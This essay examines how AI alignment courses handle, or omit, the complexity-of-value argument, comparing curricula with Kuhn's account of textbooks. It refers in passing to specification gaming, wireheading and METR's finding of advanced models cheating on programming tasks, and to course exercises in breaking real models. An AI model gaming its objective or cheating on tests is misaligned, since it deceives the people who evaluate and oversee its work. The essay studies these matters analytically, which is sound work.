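BlueDot's technical course has two labels because of one video, "Specification Gaming: How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You". Its narrator, Robert Miles, first retells the Outcome Pump story. He says the wish is very hard to make safe, however many amendments you make, unless you can specify all your values. He then calls the Lego-stacking robot a version of the same thought experiment that is much simpler to solve, and warns that a very capable system with a slightly wrong objective could be deadly. BlueDot's students therefore still encounter both complexity and fragility within a few minutes, under the name of specification gaming.

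This is not clear from the title alone, so labels based on titles could easily be wrong. Titles can also mislead in the other direction. One week of Henderson's seminar is headed "Specification and Robustness" but is about people who deliberately misuse models.

The 24 rows also don't represent 24 independent opinions. BlueDot Impact (2026) lets local groups run their own versions of its courses. The Atlas grew out of a plan to follow the structure of BlueDot's course, and MAIA's programme has that course's old name. Suppose a designer who thought the argument refuted would tell students so 30% of the time. If ten designers independently thought this, the chance that none would tell students is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If the ten courses came from only four independent decisions, the chance is 0.7^4, or 24%. So the absence of the label "superseded" is weaker evidence than the table's length suggests.

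### Kuhn on textbooks

The best-known reason for thinking that a syllabus can show what a field has settled comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that textbooks record the stable outcome of past scientific revolutions, in which scientists change their questions and standards as well as their answers. A textbook can teach students to use the current theory without explaining how scientists came to accept it. After a revolution, authors have to rewrite the textbooks, and the new versions hide that it took place. They usually contain a little history, but only the parts of earlier work that look like steps towards the present theory.

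One of Kuhn's examples is Robert Boyle, whom chemistry textbooks credit with defining a chemical element. Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional idea to argue that there are no elements. Isaac Newton similarly wrote that Galileo had discovered how a constant force of gravity makes bodies fall. Galileo's discussion of falling bodies rarely mentions forces, so Newton credited him with answering a question that Galileo had not asked.

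Kuhn accepted this as a way of teaching science, but he objected to the impression it gives that scientists have always worked on today's problems and have added facts one at a time. If he was right, a claim's presence in a textbook is good evidence that the field accepts it. Its absence is harder to interpret, because authors leave out what they have rejected and may also leave out what they take for granted.

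According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), it is controversial whether there have been any revolutions in Kuhn's strict sense. His observation about textbooks could still be correct, since authors can tidy up the history of a science that changes gradually.

### Do alignment courses resemble Kuhn's textbooks?

Some of what Kuhn described has happened in alignment. One critic said Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on wishes clearly portrayed an outer alignment problem. Yudkowsky called this anachronistic, because someone else invented the distinction between outer and inner alignment years after he wrote the essay. He also does not consider the distinction clear. Newton similarly read later ideas into Galileo's work.

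Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, tell the kind of cumulative history that Kuhn expected. They describe the study of existential risk from AI as "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". They place Yudkowsky and Bostrom in a middle period, when researchers mostly stressed how hard it is to specify goals accurately. In the modern period this difficulty reappears as the outer alignment problem. The standard reading on specification gaming, by Krakovna and colleagues, introduces the idea with an even older story, that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat.

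The comparison is weaker in other respects. The textbook writers Kuhn describes rewrite their books after a revolution, whereas BlueDot Impact rewrites its courses to keep up with the news. By September 2026, BlueDot had a lesson on responding to the attack on Hugging Face that July. Its courses are free and online, so BlueDot can replace a lesson without asking anyone to buy a new edition, and it has little reason to restrict a course to results that will last.

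Hendrycks's printed book is closer to what Kuhn had in mind, because Hendrycks wanted "time-tested" models from established disciplines. It still doesn't fit Kuhn's account exactly. Kuhn remarked that scientists preserve the names of their heroes and forget or revise their works, whereas Hendrycks's book contains much of the argument without naming the person who made it famous.

BlueDot's founders also had a different purpose from the textbook writers Kuhn described. One of them has said that the first course began as preparation for a reading group in Cambridge, which newcomers kept leaving because they couldn't follow it. In 2020 the usual advice to beginners was to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers. Some people in the field thought a course was unnecessary because anyone serious could work through the original writings. The co-founder answered that this approach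 wasted time and put off less confident people, and that a field needs people who think about its problems within a shared framework.

On this view, a curriculum helps to *create* agreement. The co-founder wrote that designing one means framing a field's problems as you see them, and that total consensus about the result is neither possible nor necessary. If thousands of newcomers learn the same framework, ideas outside it may come to seem marginal even though nobody has refuted them. One experienced organiser, sketching a more advanced course on conceptual alignment, listed eleven ideas that participants should already know. The list included orthogonality, instrumental convergence and wireheading (an AI's seizing control of its own reward signal), but not the complexity of value. The organiser made the list off the top of their head, but it suggests that at least one insider no longer counts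 the argument among the field's basic ideas.

### Four explanations for the missing name

Most of these courses never use the argument's name. Their designers may think that everyone accepts it and it needs no defence, that it is part of specification gaming, or that language models refuted it. Or they may prefer material that they can demonstrate and that helps students find work. Each explanation would lead us to expect different material elsewhere in a course.

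| If designers … | Optional readings | Exercises | Histories | Related theoretical topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept the argument | A classic statement of it | Take it for granted | Count it as an early result | Build on it |
| absorb it into specification gaming | Work on flawed objectives | Move from single failures to human values in general | Treat wishes as early cases of specification gaming | Survive if they concern objectives |
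| think it refuted | A rebuttal | Ask what was wrong with it | Describe it as a mistake | Decline if they depend on it |
| prefer what is demonstrable and useful for jobs | Older theory of all kinds | Use real models | Are short or absent | Decline whether or not they depend on it |

BlueDot's reading lists for the 2023 misspecification unit, the 2024 unit and the current technical unit include neither Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* nor Yudkowsky's essays on wishes and fragility. Barnett's piece would be an obvious optional reading if the designers thought the argument refuted, while a designer who accepted the argument might have wanted to include Yudkowsky's essays as its classic statement. The nearest thing was Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper on incomplete objectives, which was among the further readings in Ngo's curriculum.

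That paper was no longer on BlueDot Impact's list for the 2023 unit. Ngo's curriculum, which BlueDot replaced in early 2023, had already omitted Yudkowsky's two essays from its list for the week on misaligned goals. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Barnett wrote later that year, so his argument cannot explain that omission. It could explain only later changes, such as BlueDot's demotion of the goal inference essay, but BlueDot demoted its main reading on goal misgeneralisation along with it.

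The exercises give some support to three of the explanations. Ngo asked participants who had read Armstrong's post to explain why learning rewards from people ever works in practice, a question that makes sense only if one accepts that values are hard to infer. The Stanford game moves from particular failures to short specifications in general, as one would expect if its designers had absorbed the argument. Krakovna's quiz for DeepMind, by contrast, suits single cases, where a correct answer exists, and doesn't address whether *any* short objective would be adequate. BlueDot's 2024 participants tried to break real AI models, which fits a preference for practical work. In none of these exercises were participants asked what was wrong with the argument.

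The history by Burden et al. suggests that the field accepted the argument. They write, without arguing for it, that "even slightly misaligned, sufficiently powerful systems would be fatal for humanity", which is close to the claim that value is fragile. They also list the older assumptions that later researchers have challenged, including sudden progress, goal-directedness and instrumental convergence, but not the complexity of value. However, they say language models are of little use for practical tasks, so they probably wrote most of the chapter before GPT-4, and it doesn't show whether opinions changed afterwards.

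The chapter also suggests a fifth possible explanation. Burden et al. summarise the classic case for catastrophe in three steps: progress will suddenly produce a dominant AI, almost any goal would lead such an AI to seize resources, and its designers must therefore be extremely careful. They don't mention the complexity of human values. Someone who accepts this summary could believe that values are complex and still leave the argument out, because instrumental convergence already explains why the AI would be dangerous.

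Comparing this argument with other theoretical topics is the best way to distinguish doubts about it from a general loss of interest in theory. In BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, the two units on misspecification and misgeneralisation together had three hours of core resources. The 2024 unit that replaced them had two hours and ten minutes, and the current technical unit has an hour and fifty minutes. Agent foundations disappeared too, although little in that unit depended on complex values. BlueDot Impact also left out developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's structure changes during training.

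The practical explanation fits this pattern much better than refutation does. It also fits the treatment of specification gaming, which was optional in 2024 and returned to the core once METR could show advanced models cheating on real programming tasks. But BlueDot doesn't always prefer demonstrations, since it has kept Cotra's essay in the core throughout even though the essay reports no experiment. Perhaps a course for newcomers needs one clear account of why alignment could be hard, and Cotra's is easier to teach than its rivals.

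### What have course designers said?

Designers' own explanations also favour practical motives. According to BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024), BlueDot added a session on robustness, unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) and control because researchers were actively working on robustness and unlearning, and participants had expressed interest in them. BlueDot also wanted the course to have eight sessions, like most of its others, instead of seven. It did not use the extra session for the problem of what people value, so lack of space is only part of the explanation.

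BlueDot Impact is open about recruitment. It says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course" and introduces promising participants to employers. The last five sessions on its March 2024 plan were about contributing to the field and carrying out a project. Its current technical course allows an hour and fifty minutes for the core material on why building AI safely is hard, the same for choosing a focus, and another hour for writing a one-page plan.

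The organiser who listed the eleven ideas wanted a new course because BlueDot had dropped agent foundations, but called BlueDot's decision reasonable because slow theoretical research is less pressing if powerful AI may arrive soon, and many participants would have wondered why they were learning it. The organiser also suggested a debate on whether RLHF means that outer alignment will be solved by default, and regarded that question as open. This is the closest any of these designers comes to Barnett's question.

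Barak's reasons at Harvard are slightly different. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he observes that behaviour such as cheating is not always easy to define, and concludes that measurement and evaluation should play a significant part in the course. The same observation could instead have led him to ask why definitions fail.

None of these statements mentions the complexity-of-value argument. BlueDot's 2024 note on technical moral philosophy comes closest, but BlueDot could have written it whether it thought the argument was correct, wrong or hard to make progress on. The evidence of motive also comes mostly from one organisation. The Atlas is better explained by acceptance, since Grey and Segerie assert that a full request involves all human values and then move on. Hendrycks makes the general point through proxies, so absorption explains his book better. None of the designers has told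 students that language models refuted the argument, though some may privately think so.

### What do students lose?

A student whose course omits the argument has no good reply to the natural suggestion that developers should give the AI a simple, attractive goal such as making people happy. Instrumental convergence supplies part of the reply, because an AI with that goal might seize power to pursue it, but it doesn't explain why the resulting world would be bad. A student who would welcome a powerful AI devoted to happiness needs to hear the example of the brains set to maximum happiness.

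Absorption can lead students to draw the wrong lesson from a good example. A student who has seen only cases like the boat race, where the intended goal is easy to state, may conclude that careful people would avoid the problem. Others may wrongly take the boat race as proof that human values are complex.

When a course reframes the difficulty as one of motivation, students learn to ask whether an AI will act on human values but not how accurately it has to represent them. If researchers found a reliable way to make a model adopt any goal they could describe, they would solve the motivation problem but still have to choose the goal. They would need to know whether "do what the user intends" is precise enough for a system that can reshape the world, and how much harm a small error in the goal would do.

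Teaching the full argument has drawbacks too. Students may think that the theorem about random strings proves something about human values, or that the Outcome Pump predicts how a chatbot will handle requests. The argument also takes time to teach. Google DeepMind's course is for people with little time and lasts 75 minutes, so a lesson on Frankena's list would displace something else.

There is a reasonable case that most students lose nothing. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, or studies their internal workings, can do the job without an opinion on whether hedonism is true. Students also still get the practical advice under other names, such as not optimising a simple objective too hard, learning from people, and continuing to check the results. Kuhn's account of science teaching supports this. A chemist can use the concept of an element without knowing that Boyle denied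 that elements exist.

But chemists can forget what Boyle was arguing because they now have a much better theory of elements. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how exact an AI's values must be. One forum commenter wrote that, now that there are language models trained to follow instructions, the complexity thesis is no longer obviously true and "requires a modern defense". The commenter thought the usual arguments still worked, because nobody knows how to specify a language model's preferences. Whether or not that is right, a course can't assume that students already understand the thesis. Forgetting the original argument matters most for the few students who will help decide what goals to train into systems that act with little supervision.

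Nobody has measured these losses. BlueDot's co-founder acknowledges that a course's effects are hard to identify because the people who enrol are already interested in the subject. A modest test would be to ask students from different courses whether the boat race and the Outcome Pump illustrate the same problem. Students who understood the general claim should be able to explain why one better rule would fix the boat's reward, but adding even a hundred rules to the wish would not make it safe.
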